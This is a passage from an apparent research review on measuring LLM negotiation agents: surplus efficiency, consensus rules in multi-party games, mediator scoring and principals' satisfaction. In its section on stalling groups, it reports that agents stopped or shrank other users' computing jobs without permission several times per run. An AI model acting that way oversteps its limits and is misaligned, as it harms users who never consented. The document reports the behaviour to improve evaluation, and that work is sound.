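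The buyer's utility is its base value for the product, minus the price, plus the value it places on the other terms. The seller's utility is the price, minus its base cost, plus the value it places on the other terms. The price cancels when the two utilities are added, so the parties can create value only through the other terms. Dividing each side's surplus by *Z*, the largest possible joint surplus, gives *r*₁ and *r*₂. A deal between one buyer and one seller is efficient when *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 1.

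In the latest version of the paper, the results are:

| Model | Negotiations that timed out | Joint surplus (*r*₁ + *r*₂), all tasks | Smaller of the two shares, all tasks | GlobalScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.148 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 0.41 | 0.119 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 0.43 | 0.126 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 0.35 | 0.083 | 25.1 |
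| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.085 | 22.9 |

Nearly all the negotiations ended before the deadline, but few of the agreements were efficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 21.2% of its agreements within 0.05 of the frontier, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. Liu, Gu and colleagues also count the deals that were both efficient and fair, where fair means that *r*₁ × *r*₂ is at least 0.20. On the frontier, this allows splits as uneven as about 72 to 28. Even so, 8.5% of Claude's agreements and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's qualified, and no model exceeded 8.9%. Most of Claude's lead in efficiency therefore came from deals that were efficient but not fair.

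Some of the shortfall comes from the way the benchmark defines *Z*. In the 120 tasks with several buyers or sellers, *Z* is the most any pair could have produced. Two agents who make the best deal open to them still fall short if another pairing would have been better. This makes sense for judging a whole market, but it means more than 21.2% of Claude's deals may have been efficient for the two agents who made them. The definition may also explain part of the drop in the average GlobalScore from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in the larger markets.

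A low timeout rate doesn't mean the agreements were worth making, either. InternVL3-38B's joint surplus averaged 0.57 over its agreements but 0.29 over all tasks, with failures and deals that left someone worse off than no deal counted as zero. Timeouts can explain only a small part of that gap, and most of it probably comes from agreements that one side should have refused.

The GlobalScore combines everything in one number. A valid deal in round *t* scores

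0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4*r*₁*r*₂).

An even split of the full surplus in the first round scores 100. A first-round deal that gives each side only a quarter of *Z* scores 40, and so does one that splits the full surplus 93 to 7. Because a score of about 40 can mean either that the agents wasted half of the value or that they gave nearly all of it to one side, the two numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ are more informative.

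Liu, Gu and colleagues also rescored the finished contracts with other utility functions. With the original functions, Gemini led Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the average Nash product by 0.075 to 0.064. When each extra unit of a good term added less than the one before, Claude led by 0.071 to 0.068. The agents had negotiated for the original utilities, so the new scores don't measure how well they pursued their actual goals. But the change in order shows that a ranking can depend on the evaluator's choice of utility function. All the scores were low regardless of the function used, compared with a best possible average of 0.25.

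### A random deal as a baseline

The share of the available value that agents realise is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the value of a random acceptable deal. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents from two model families negotiated five issues with five options each, which makes 3,125 possible contracts. They agreed in 96.2% of 160 negotiations and realised 79.5% of the largest possible joint value on average. A contract drawn at random from those that both sides would accept realises 75.9%, so the agents closed only about 15% of the gap between a random acceptable deal and the best one.

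Of the deals, 0.7%, or one in 154, were exactly Pareto efficient, compared with 1.1% of random acceptable contracts. The 0.7% is not comparable with the 21.2% in AgenticPay, which counts nearly efficient deals as efficient. With thousands of possible contracts, a deal can fall short of exact efficiency by a trivial amount, so it helps to report the size of the loss as well.

One of the five issues needed no trade, because both sides wanted the same option. The agents missed that option in 76.6% of their deals, about as often as if they had picked acceptable contracts at random. When Li and colleagues asked a model to read the transcripts from a negotiator's position and name the other side's top priority, it was right 51.2% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Its answers also shifted when the researchers changed only the model's own preferences, which suggests that it partly assumed the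 other side shared them.

### Why knowing the other side's priorities helped so little

If agents make poor deals because they misread each other, telling them the other side's priorities should help. Cosentino and colleagues tested this in the ten-term car sale described earlier, using normalised utilities. The averages below cover completed deals only:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Sum | No deal |
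|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

The information did improve the deals slightly. In a second set of runs, telling both sides cut the average distance to the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. But the gains went mainly to the buyer, whoever had the information. If failed negotiations count as zero, informing only the seller even lowered the sum, from about 0.95 to 0.87, and left the buyer no better off. (The extra failures may be due to chance, since they did not recur with a second model.)

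The researchers used three measures to find out what went wrong. One was belief accuracy. A language model read each agent's private reasoning and listed what the agent thought the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five highest priorities and the right direction, such as "lower price". Informed buyers' accuracy was above 70% by the middle of the negotiation, so they had understood the information.

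The other two measures compare each offer with the agent's previous one. The concession is how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ),

where Δ is the change in a term and *d* is +1 or −1, depending on whether the agent thinks the other side wants more or less of it. The own gain is the average movement on the agent's own *K* highest priorities, counted as positive when it favours the agent:

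*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(θ) × Δ,

where θ is the agent's weight for the term. Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in value for the buyer's old car. It shortens delivery by 0.3 of the permitted range because it thinks the buyer is in a hurry, and raises the price by 0.1. Then *c* = 0.3 and *g* = (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05, so the seller got something in return. If it shortens delivery and leaves the rest alone, *g* is zero.

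When the agents made concessions, they typically gained almost nothing or lost out. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000. In the two-issue example, this would be like agreeing to early delivery without asking for payment now. Having the list seemed to make this worse, since the side that had it tended to get the least in return for its concessions. The final price also depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

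The own-gain measure may be somewhat too harsh, because an agent could concede in one turn and gain from it in the next. The instructions may also have encouraged soft bargaining. They told both agents that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. The reservation value was the utility of the worst contract the agent was allowed to sign, so agents had little reason to walk away. But the prompt also told informed agents to use the other side's priorities as leverage and never to concede on them without getting something in return, and they often did so anyway.

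Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan a trade before every offer, naming one thing to give and one to ask for. Among informed agents, the distance to the frontier barely changed (0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it), while failures rose from 13% to 20%. In one transcript, the buyer offered a down payment of 15% in exchange for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's reversed what the buyer had asked for and ignored the down payment the buyer had offered.

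Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results for sellers. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016, and planning trades again brought no clear gain in efficiency. But this time the buyers accommodated the seller's wishes too, whereas buyers in the first experiment had tended to resist them.

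## Measuring consensus among three or more parties

Two parties have a deal when both accept the same terms. With three or more, a rule has to specify how many must accept, whether any one party can block a deal, and how to treat a party that never answers. The consensus rate is the share of these negotiations that end in a deal under that rule, and it means very little unless the rule is stated.

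### One set of positions under six rules

Suppose a developer, a funder, a city, a union and a residents' group negotiate ten building projects. They end with these positions on the last proposal for each:

| Projects | Developer | Funder | City | Union | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | silent |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
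| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The consensus rate can be anything from 20% to 90%:

| Rule | Consensus rate |
|---|---|
| All five say yes | 20% |
| Nobody says no, so silence counts as consent | 40% |
| Four of five, including the developer and the funder | 60% |
| All four say yes, and the residents have no seat | 60% |
| Any four of five | 80% |
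| Any three of five | 90% |

Leaving the residents out triples the unanimity rate even though no party's position changes, so a report should list which parties it includes. It should also count silent parties separately, because the residents' silence in those two projects may mean that they had no objection or that their agent crashed before it read the proposal.

Agreement rate also depends on group size. If each party independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 0.9, two parties both accept 81% of the time, and six parties all accept 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Requiring only five of the six to accept raises this to 89%, or 77% if two of the six hold a veto. Real acceptances are rarely independent, but a unanimity rate for six parties is still not comparable with a two-party agreement rate.

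A rule that produces more agreement may also produce worse decisions. In question-answering tests described in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), simple voting had the highest agreement rate, but rules that required consensus did consistently better on questions with no answer, which are a little like no-deal cases.

### Failed votes and missing proposals

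The recount above keeps the positions fixed, but agents might make different offers under a different rule. Ali (2026) tested this in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, with GPT-4.1 playing three representatives. They had eight plans to choose from, and exactly one would leave all three groups better off than no deal. One representative chose the final offer, and then all three voted.

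Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, only 2 of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone. The agents hardly adapted to the stricter rule. None of the offers made under majority rule had unanimous support, so the agents reached only two more unanimous deals when they knew that everyone had to agree.

Ali then ran 60 simpler games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In one game, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first, who controlled the offer, proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted no. Someone who saw only the voting record would think the second representative had blocked a deal, although it had asked for one that benefited everyone.

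The party that would lose made such a request in all 60 games, but only 6 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. This is no better than choosing at random, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. The voters approved all 37 offers that benefited every group, and the party that would have lost rejected the other 83. The proposer was therefore at fault, and an evaluator could discover this only from a log that included requests as well as votes.

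### The six-party scoreable games

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted an exercise for teaching negotiation into what is now a common test of group negotiation. One party wants to build something, a second funds it, and four others, including a union and an environmental group, have their own interests. They negotiate five issues with three to five options each, which gives 720 possible deals.

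Each of the six parties has secret scores for the options, adding up to at most 100, and a minimum threshold. The parties discuss proposals for 24 rounds, and then the builder makes the final proposal. The deal succeeds if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the builder and the funder. In the base game, 55 of the 720 possible deals satisfy this rule, and 12 meet all six thresholds.

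The researchers reported three rates:

- The five-of-six rate is the share of games whose final deal succeeds under that rule.
- The six-of-six rate is the share whose final deal meets every threshold.
- The "any" rate is the share in which the builder proposed a successful deal at some point, even if it later dropped it.

GPT-4 scored 81%, 33% and 100% with its best prompt. With other prompts that also told it to reason step by step, its five-of-six rate fell as low as 15%.

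The software in this game counts a party as agreeing to a deal when the party's score meets its threshold, without taking a vote. An agent therefore cannot inflate the agreement rate by accepting a bad deal, but a party can count as agreeing even if its agent argued against the deal to the end. The game measures whether the group found acceptable terms, which is easier than getting everyone to accept them.

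### What the reproduction found

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more models and found several faults in the software. One fault affected the leakage rate, which is how often agents revealed their secret scores. Each agent wrote private notes and a public answer in the same output, separated by tags. If a model left out a tag, the software showed its notes to everyone. Most of the leaks in the reproduction happened this way, so the leakage rate largely measured how well models followed the output format.

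Two other faults could raise the consensus rate. The scoring program lowered the builder's threshold by 10 points, so more deals counted as acceptable. If the builder failed to produce a valid final deal, the program used the builder's last valid deal instead.

Even with these faults corrected, the results varied widely between games. The table gives the five-of-six rate followed by the six-of-six rate, with the original results for GPT-4:

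| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81% / 33% | 55% / 5% | 80% / 0% | 85% / 0% |
| Game 1 | 65% / 10% | 35% / 5% | 25% / 5% | 80% / 30% |
| Game 2 | 70% / 40% | 15% / 15% | 40% / 40% | 30% / 15% |
| Game 3 | 86% / 81% | 55% / 55% | 0% / 0% | 80% / 80% |

Mistral-Small nearly matched Qwen2.5-72B in the base game but failed every time in game 3. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because each rate comes from only 20 runs. An observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%.

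The gap between the two rates is just as informative, because a five-of-six rate of about 80% can mean that everyone gains or that someone always loses. All 17 of Qwen2.5-72B's successful deals in the base game left one party below its threshold, while all 16 in game 3 satisfied everyone. An evaluator should also record which party fell below its threshold, since sacrificing the same party every time is a different problem from sacrificing a different one each time.

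Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each party in turn changes the deal, one issue at a time, until the deal meets that party's threshold. In the base game, the program satisfied all six parties 47% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. Two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 did so 55% and 65% of the time. In further tests with GPT-4o mini, agreement rose when there were fewer parties or lower thresholds.

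### Full, partial and latent agreement

A low consensus rate could mean that the group never found an acceptable deal, or that it found one but didn't settle on it. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases in a harder version of the game, where only 21 of the 720 possible deals succeed and only 3 satisfy all six parties. Full agreement means the final deal satisfies all six, and partial agreement means it satisfies at least five, including both veto holders. Latent agreement means someone proposed a successful deal at some point in the negotiation.

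Over 500 runs, GPT-4.1 without any help had a latent agreement rate of 97%, a partial rate of 76% and a full rate of 37%. It is tempting to conclude that the group threw away a unanimous deal in 60% of runs. But a deal needs to satisfy only five parties to count as latent agreement, so the gap combines two failures. Subtracting each rate from the one before it separates them:

| How the run ended | GPT-4.1 alone | Estimates from offers | Estimates from offers and statements |
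|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever proposed a successful deal | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Someone proposed one, but the final deal failed | 21% | 7% | 9% |
| The final deal left one party out | 39% | 36% | 27% |
| The final deal satisfied all six | 37% | 56% | 62% |

GPT-4.1 almost always found a successful deal, but in 21% of runs the builder finished with a worse one, presumably because it could not identify which earlier proposals the other parties could accept. In another 39%, it missed the few deals that would also have satisfied the last party. Better knowledge of what the other parties want should help with both problems, while more rounds of searching would do little about the first.

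The researchers' method gives each agent such knowledge by keeping a list of hypotheses about every other party's priorities. After each offer and statement, the agent updates the probability of each hypothesis *h*:

P(*h* | offer, statement) ∝ P(offer | *h*) × P(statement | *h*) × P(*h*).

Suppose the union gives compensation a weight of either 0.5 or 0.2, and the agent considers both equally likely. The union then says that compensation is important. The method sets the probability of that statement equal to the weight, so the probability that the weight is 0.5 rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 71%. If the union's offer is also twice as likely with a weight of 0.5 as with 0.2, the probability rises to 83%. The calculation assumes that statements are broadly truthful, so its result would be misleading if a party bluffed about its priorities.

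Most of the improvement came from analysing offers, an older technique that raised full agreement from 37% to 56%. Analysing statements as well raised it to 62%, a further gain of borderline statistical significance. When every agent instead asked the language model to guess the others' scores directly, full agreement fell to 32%, although the builder's guesses were on average almost as accurate as the best method's estimates.

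### When agents vote against their own interests

In a test with recorded votes, an evaluator can compare each vote with the voter's interests. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which five parties voted on every proposal and four votes were needed to pass it. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail. Every game contained a deal that suited the other four, so they could always reach agreement without the saboteur, who could have blocked any deal if the rules had required unanimity.

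The third column below gives the share of agreements in which a party accepted less than its own threshold. The last gives the consensus rate without them:

| Model | Consensus rate | Agreements below a threshold | Rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
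| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 42% |

By the raw rate, both models are better without reasoning. Once the bad agreements are gone, both are better with it.

Agents can also have useful information and fail to act on it. Sarker and colleagues let agents score their trust in each other and carry the scores from game to game. In one setting, Grok agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 91% of assessments, yet they reached agreement in only 36% to 45% of games, no more often than agents without scores. When the prompt included instructions for using the same scores, the agreement rate rose by 17 to 31 percentage points.

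### Stalling in larger groups

Groups of agents can fail to agree even when none of them has anything at stake. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked small Qwen3 models, which are weak by current standards, to settle on any number that one of them had started with. Only 42% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate fell from 47% with four agents to 33% with sixteen, and most of the failures were timeouts. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious cut the larger model's success rate from 75% to 59%, although none were.

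Much stronger models stall as well when each works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The users shared a computing budget, a release deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the first three settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

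| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10%, or fewer than two agents on average, in groups of sixteen. The larger groups also faced different scenarios, which may explain part of the decline. Counting silence as consent would have made the groups of sixteen look nearly unanimous.

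The most likely cause is that no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. When the researchers added a lead agent that ranked jobs by value, teams of four and eight agents did better than the single agent. Teams of sixteen also improved, but less. Before concluding that users' interests conflict in a stalled group, an evaluator should therefore check whether any agent was assigned to set priorities.

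The log of a group order can record an agreement that never happened. In each order, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and any agent could place the order for everyone. Teams honoured the request about half as often as a single agent did. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47% to 67%. It often checked out before the message arrived. The log shows a completed order whether or not the agent had the request in view.

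The researchers then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of the runs it had previously failed. Rerunning them without the rule fixed 46%, so a test that lacked this comparison would have greatly overstated the rule's benefit.

Group value can also hide a lack of consent. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually achieved more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. An evaluator who looked only at the total would favour the agents that ignored the other users. (A language model judged whether there was permission, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.)

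### Scoring a mediator in ProMediate

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tracks agreement turn by turn, whereas all the tests so far record it as either reached or not. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the participants in six exercises from Harvard Law School's negotiation programme, and a second AI acts as a mediator that decides when to speak and what to say.

GPT-4.1 reads each message and updates its score for the speaker's attitude to any topic the message mentions. Scores for other topics stay the same. GPT-4.1 then scores how far each pair of participants agrees on each topic, from 0 to 1, by averaging five ratings: shared goals, common understanding, agreement on terms, cooperative tone and shared decision-making. The group's consensus is the average over all pairs.

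From these scores, the researchers calculate several measures:

- Consensus change is the average consensus over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.
- Topic efficiency is the change on one topic divided by the number of turns that mention it.
- Response latency is the number of turns between a sharp drop in consensus and the mediator's next message.
- Mediator effectiveness is the trend in consensus over the five turns after an intervention minus the trend over the five turns before.

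Human reviewers accepted 83.5% of the extracted attitudes. When they judged which of two excerpts showed more consensus, they agreed with the scores in 91% of cases.

The paper tests a generic mediator with simple instructions and a "social" one that looks for misunderstandings, strong emotions and faulty reasoning. The table gives consensus change in percentage points:

| Participants' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
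|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The abstract highlights the last row, where the social mediator beat the generic one by 3.6 points. Averaged over all four rows, the gains are 13.6 points with no mediator, 13.1 with the generic one and 14.5 with the social one. Mediation therefore made little difference overall, and it may have been harmful when people were avoiding difficult topics. Each figure is based on 30 conversations, so even the larger differences are uncertain.

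Speed is also hard to interpret. The paper defines latency in turns but reports it in seconds, and it treats latency as infinite if the mediator never responds. A finite average must therefore leave those cases out, which creates the same problem as averaging time to agreement over settled cases only. The social mediator responded to competing participants in 3.7 seconds, compared with 16 for the generic one. But among three models tested as mediators in one scenario, the slowest produced the largest gain in consensus and the fastest produced the smallest.

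Consensus often fell right after an intervention that GPT-4.1 had rated highly, and the two measures of mediator quality were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues suggest that some participants resist good advice, and that a good mediator may bring hidden disagreements into the open. If so, five turns is too short a period to judge an intervention.

### Persuasion, compromise or conformity

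Consensus may rise because people have changed their minds, accepted less than they wanted in return for something, or stopped objecting. In the scoreable games, the scores never change, so persuasion is impossible. An agent that accepts a deal above its threshold has compromised, and one that accepts a deal below it has made a mistake or gone along with the group.

ProMediate can't separate these explanations because it scores only what participants say in public. Its consensus score can also rise when participants get no closer to agreeing on the terms. If the rating for cooperative tone rises by 0.2 and the other four ratings stay the same, consensus rises by 4 points, which is about the social mediator's entire advantage over no mediator among competing participants. A report should therefore give the rating for agreement on terms separately.

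To find out whether opinions have really changed, an evaluator can ask each participant privately before and after the talks. If someone accepts the deal in public, holds the same private view as before and has gained nothing in return, conformity is the likely explanation. (Pressure on a lone dissenter is a question of consent, which needs its own checks.)

Conformity is a risk with language models. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 2,677 records of groups that reached decisions in a flawed way. In 1,053 of them, agents agreed because others had agreed, or took the agreement itself as evidence. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes simulated groups that converged more than the human groups they imitated, even when the researchers stopped them from finishing early.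 But on subjective questions, the simulated groups converged too little. Tests with simulated participants may therefore overestimate or underestimate a mediator's effect.

In the best-known study of AI mediation, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people. Group members wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted statements that they might all support. As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains, the system generated 16 drafts at a time, predicted how each member would rank them and kept the winner. The members then ranked four such winners themselves, wrote criticisms of the chosen statement and received a revised version.

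Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. This could have happened because the statements favoured the majority and the minority gave in. To check, the researchers converted each opinion and each winning statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then estimated how much each opinion contributed to the statement. In a group of five with one dissenter, the dissenter's proportionate weight would be 20%. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a review of the findings, reports that the first statements gave minorities about their proportionate weight and the revised ones gave them more.

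This is good evidence that the system did not just write up the majority's view, but weaker evidence that the minority agreed with the result, because a statement can describe an objection at length and then reject it. An evaluator can test agreement more directly by comparing how the majority and the minority rated the final statement.

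## Measuring the satisfaction of the people represented

Prices, limits and votes leave out some of what people want from a negotiation. A supplier may care whether the buyer will treat it fairly next year, and a tenant may care whether the landlord listened. Evaluators can ask people about these concerns, but people often cannot tell how good a deal their agent got, so satisfaction ratings cannot replace measures of the deal itself.

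### Whose satisfaction, and when to ask

The principal's satisfaction affects whether it will keep using the agent, and the counterpart's satisfaction affects whether it will deal with that principal again. The result may also affect people who took no part, such as warehouse staff who must receive deliveries at the hour a purchasing agent accepted. An agent can please one of these groups in ways that harm another, so an average over all of them would hide differences between them. When the principal is an organisation, a report should state who answered, since the manager who approved a cheap contract and the staff who use the product may disagree.

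*What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) asked 103 students, community members and professional negotiators to list what had mattered to them in past negotiations. Half did not mention the tangible terms. Effects on people outside the negotiation made up about 6% of the items listed, but those who listed them rated them about as important as the terms in business negotiations and more important than the terms in personal ones.

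The best time to survey people depends on the question. Right after a negotiation, they remember whether the other side listened, but they do not yet know whether the goods will arrive or the flat is noisy. A survey some weeks later can cover this, though the answers will also depend on luck and on how the counterpart behaves. Evaluators should also survey people when a negotiation ends without a deal. Otherwise they will miss people whose agents failed to close a good deal or rightly refused a bad one.

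### The Subjective Value Inventory

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu call the social and emotional results of a negotiation its subjective value, and they developed a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, to measure it. They had experts sort the things people said they valued in a negotiation, found four groups, and wrote four questions for each. People answer each question on a scale from 1 to 7.

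| Feelings about | What the four questions cover | Correlation with points won |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Satisfaction with one's own result and with the balance between the sides; a sense of having lost; whether the terms meet objective standards | 0.25 |
| Oneself | Losing face; keeping to one's principles; feeling competent; behaving appropriately | −0.06 |
| The process | Whether the other side considered one's wishes and listened; fairness; ease of reaching agreement | 0.16 |
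| The relationship | Overall impression of the other side; trust; satisfaction with the relationship; a good basis for the future | 0.05 |

On two of the 16 questions, about having lost and losing face, higher answers indicate lower satisfaction, so an evaluator subtracts them from 8 before averaging. None of the questions covers outsiders, who need a separate survey.

The correlations come from 104 business students who negotiated a deal over recycling equipment. Only the first is clearly different from zero, and it is weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more satisfied of two students in the same role won more points about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weak correlation is not surprising, because even someone who knows exactly what a deal is worth rarely knows what the other side would have accepted or what others got in the same position.

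A shorter survey loses some of this detail. Answers to a single question about satisfaction with the settlement correlated at 0.83 with feelings about the outcome but only 0.61 with feelings about the relationship.

Evaluators also have to change the inventory when an agent does the bargaining. The question "Did you behave according to your own principles and values?" has to be about the agent instead, and principals have to read the transcript before they can say whether the other side listened. The original validation may not apply to the changed inventory.

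### What satisfaction predicted

The strongest argument for measuring satisfaction is that it predicts whether people will want to work together again. Weeks after the exercise, Curhan and colleagues had the students rate their past counterparts as possible teammates for another graded exercise. Students whose subjective value was one standard deviation higher rated their counterparts 0.42 standard deviations higher, compared with only 0.05 for the points they had won. Students who had won more points were, if anything, slightly less interested in staying in touch.

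Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, studied people who negotiated twice. Those who felt better after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even after the researchers accounted for the first round's economic results. A firm that scores its agent on price alone could therefore reward it for damaging relationships that would have been profitable later. This matters more for a supplier contract than for the sale of a used bike. But these results don't prove that satisfaction caused the better second round, because people who bargain well together may be both happier and more successful.

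Satisfaction also depends on what people expected. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu cite experiments in which negotiators with higher aspirations got better results and felt worse about them. An agent could raise its satisfaction score by telling its principal to expect very little. To detect this, an evaluator can record the principal's expectations before the agent can influence them.

### Worse prices and similar ratings in Project Deal

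*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested whether people notice when a weaker agent represents them. Anthropic ran a week-long market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised and haggled in a workplace chat without consulting anyone.

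Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. The employees saw the results of all four markets and filled in a survey before they learned which one was real or how the four differed.

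| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |
| Fairness rating of a deal (1 to 7) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku | not given |
| Preferred market, among people who had each model once | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku | 0.345 |

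The price differences are large for items that average about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Each person took part in about 5.4 deals in the real market, so someone with the weaker model would lose roughly $14 through worse prices, in addition to the two missed deals.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The survey is consistent with this, but it was too small to show it. Of the 28 people, 17 preferred their Opus market, and at least 20 would have had to for the result to be statistically significant. If 61% of people in general prefer Opus, as in this sample, a study of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. Anthropic would have needed about 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The true difference in satisfaction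 is just as uncertain and could be anything from 0.3 points in favour of Haiku to 0.7 in favour of Opus.

The 11 people who preferred their Haiku market may have had good reason. They were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and a person can reasonably prefer overpaying by $3 for an item they want over getting a bargain on one they don't.

The average fairness rating could hide unfair deals even in a large sample. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so ten deals rated 1 and ten rated 7 would average 4, the fair midpoint. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, an agent that took advantage of buyers when selling and of sellers when buying would also average about 4. Reporting the ratings' average distance from 4 would reveal the unfairness in both cases.

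The employees could compare four results, whereas an ordinary principal sees only one. Someone whose agent sold a bike for $38 cannot know that another agent would have got $65. Satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect a bad price or a missed deal unless the principal has something to compare the result with. It also doesn't reflect deception that the principal has not discovered.

Satisfaction is more useful for faults that the principal can see, such as an unwanted purchase or an embarrassing message. It can also show that an agent accepted a worse price to do what its principal wanted. One employee told Claude that, among coworkers, "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". If the agent accepted a lower price to be friendly, an evaluator using surplus efficiency would count this as weak bargaining.

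In the survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay for such an agent. That is encouraging, but the respondents were volunteers from an AI company and had been spending their employer's money.

### Testing what the agent knows about its principal

One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the person already owned. The purchase matched the person's taste, but the agent had no information about what they already had. Better bargaining would have lowered the price without preventing the mistake.

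Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined this problem in a simpler market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing would match on 22 or 23.

Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but the agents still had a poor guide to what to trade for. They traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they did not know enough about the people they represented. Anthropic also reran the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the earlier Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively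 had no significant effect on its sales or prices.

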